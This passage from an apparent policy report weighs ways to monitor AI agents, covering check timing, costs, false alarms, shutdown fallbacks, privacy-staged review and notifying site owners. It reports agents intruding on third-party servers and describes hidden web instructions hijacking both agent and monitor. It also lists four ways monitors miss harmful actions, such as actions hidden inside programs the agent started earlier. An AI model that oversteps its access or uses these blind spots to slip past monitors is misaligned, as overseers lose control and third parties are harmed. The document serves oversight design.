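Monitors also share some of the agent's weaknesses. Shavit and colleagues point out that a web page with hidden instructions could hijack both an agent and the monitor that reads the same page. A monitor built on another company's model might be less likely to fail in the same way, but text that works against one model often works against others.

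### The power to stop the agent in time

A monitor can check each action before it runs, review the work asynchronously, or combine the two and hold up only the riskiest actions. If each check takes two seconds and an agent makes 50 tool calls, three of them risky, checking every call beforehand adds 100 seconds, while holding up only the risky ones adds six.

| | Check before every action | Check before risky actions | Asynchronous review |
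|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the user | 100 seconds | 6 seconds | None |
| Cost of the checks | Highest, since the monitor needs the background to all 50 actions | Lower, plus the cost of identifying risky actions | Lowest if the monitor reads the work once |
| Harm it can prevent | The action itself, if the monitor recognises it | The same, if the action counts as risky | Usually only what the agent does next |

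Monitoring costs vary widely. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript before each action reads about 25 times as much text as one that reads it once at the end, assuming every step adds the same amount of text. Reusing earlier computations can reduce the extra computation. Shavit and colleagues estimate that using the same model to check all of an agent's output may double the computing cost, compared with the roughly 20% that OpenAI reports for its layered system. They also predicted that competition would pressure companies to cut back on monitoring so they could lower prices.

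Checking every action also multiplies false alarms. With 10 million daily sessions of 50 actions each, a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of actions would interrupt almost 5% of legitimate sessions, or nearly half a million a day. If a slower check cleared 99% of those flags, people would still have to resolve about 5,000 a day while the agents waited. Checking only three actions per session would reduce that to about 300.

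Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, argues that the need for real-time detection depends on an action's stakes, whether it is reversible, and what the agent's design allows the agent to do. Shavit and colleagues add that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need prior approval. By that standard, many small intrusions, including the one at the timber supplier, call for a check beforehand.

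The best compromise is probably to pause a short list of actions for review before they run: using a credential the user did not supply, running commands on someone else's server, changing or posting content there, and sending files out. Asynchronous review could cover the rest and look for plans that unfold over many steps, which checks of single actions tend to miss.

METR has described a basic monitor for evaluations that works before the action. According to The Indian Express, an AI system reviews each action the agent proposes, and if it judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the evaluation and asks a person to decide. METR identified four ways this can fail:

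- The action falls outside the monitor's criteria. A monitor that looks for break-ins might ignore agents posting on a wiki.
- The monitor never sees the action, perhaps because it happens inside a program that the agent started earlier.
- The monitor sees the action but does not recognise the problem.
- The monitor raises the alarm, but the human reviewer wrongly clears it, much as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June.

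The system stops a harmful action only if all four of these steps work. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the system would stop about 66% of harmful actions. A lab that reports only how well its monitor recognises bad actions is describing only one of the four steps.

Human reviewers need the means to act on an alert. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people can oversee agents only if builders deliberately give them workable ways to do so, and criticises the common belief that putting a person in the loop is enough. Jenkins and colleagues name four conditions: the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. OpenAI's responders apparently had no such procedure in June.

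Shutting an agent down can cause problems. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations when someone switches it off. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message to the two people already invited. An agent halted on a third party's server might leave a half-written file or an open login, so its fallback should include logging out and listing what it changed. The shutdown should also stop any helpers the agent has started.

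The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used several of these measures in testing. After the incident it reported in August, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute made three changes before resuming most of its work around the end of September: it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs the tests. Restricting internet access limits the damage when the monitor misses something, but few customers could accept such restrictions because their agents need the open web to be useful.

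### Review that respects privacy

If agents take over a large share of people's errands and office work, records about agents will also reveal a lot about people. Chan adds that agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of their activity passes through a few companies. A government or a company could abuse that access. Shavit and colleagues worry that users will censor themselves even when the monitoring is meant only to help them, and that authoritarian governments could use it to control people.

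Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar conflict in medicine. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake must be auditable, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They recommend mechanisms that reveal only the evidence needed for a particular review, and retention rules that separate routine data from evidence of an incident.

Chan suggests limiting both how detailed the information is and how many records each party can reach. In the timber supplier's case, a lab could proceed in stages:

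1. Software counts connections to the supplier's address without identifying any customer.
2. If the count looks odd, a reviewer sees the relevant lines of the ledger, with the customer's name removed.
3. If those lines suggest an intrusion, the reviewer sees the part of the transcript around the tool call.
4. The lab reveals the customer's identity to an outsider only if that party shows a compelling need, or a neutral adjudicator approves.

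Most honest customers would never get past the first stage. The supplier could learn what the agent took and which key to replace without learning why the furniture maker wanted the prices.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest privacy designs restrict who can read a customer's records but leave the first investigation to the customer. They include no neutral party who could examine the evidence when the lab suspects something and the customer denies it. Chan mentions data trusts, in which accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. A trust might suit hospitals or banks that share a regulator, but its staff would need to understand agents' records and be able to act within hours.

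### A route for telling the affected party

A lab that finds an intrusion needs to know whom to tell. Since 2022, an internet standard called security.txt has let website owners publish a contact for security reports in a file at a fixed place on their site. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the owner creates the file and somebody reads the messages. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to a generic inbox and lost time that a direct contact might have saved.

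A useful notice would give the time of access, the systems the agent reached, the credentials the owner should replace, and what the agent copied or changed. It should also state what the lab does not know. For a customer's agent, the lab would need permission in its contract to send such a notice, and a rule for deciding which cases are serious enough to report. Without that rule, website owners could receive thousands of messages about harmless visits and start ignoring them.

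Owners also need a way to contact the lab. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues listed as open questions how a third party could tell a user that an agent was causing harm, and when an outsider should have the right to have the agent stopped. An identifier in the supplier's log would make telling the user fairly simple. The supplier would send the identifier and the time to the lab, which could find the session, stop the agent if it was still running, and contact the customer.

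Without an identifier, the lab could search its ledger for agents that contacted the supplier's address at that time. It would first have to confirm that the person asking controls the website, or a competitor could use the service to find out who visits the supplier. The lab could do this as other internet services already do, by having the owner place a code on the site. But the supplier would still have to guess which lab to ask, unless a shared reporting desk forwarded complaints to every major lab and cloud platform and each of them agreed to search its records.

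Someone also has to be responsible for sending the notice. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake that instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer, the company that deployed the agent, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

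The same confusion could leave the timber supplier uninformed if the lab waits for the furniture maker to call and the furniture maker assumes the lab already has. A contract could prevent this by giving the customer two days to notify the owner and requiring the lab to notify the owner if the customer doesn't confirm that it has done so. Two days is too long when a live password is involved, so the lab should be free to warn the owner at once in that case.
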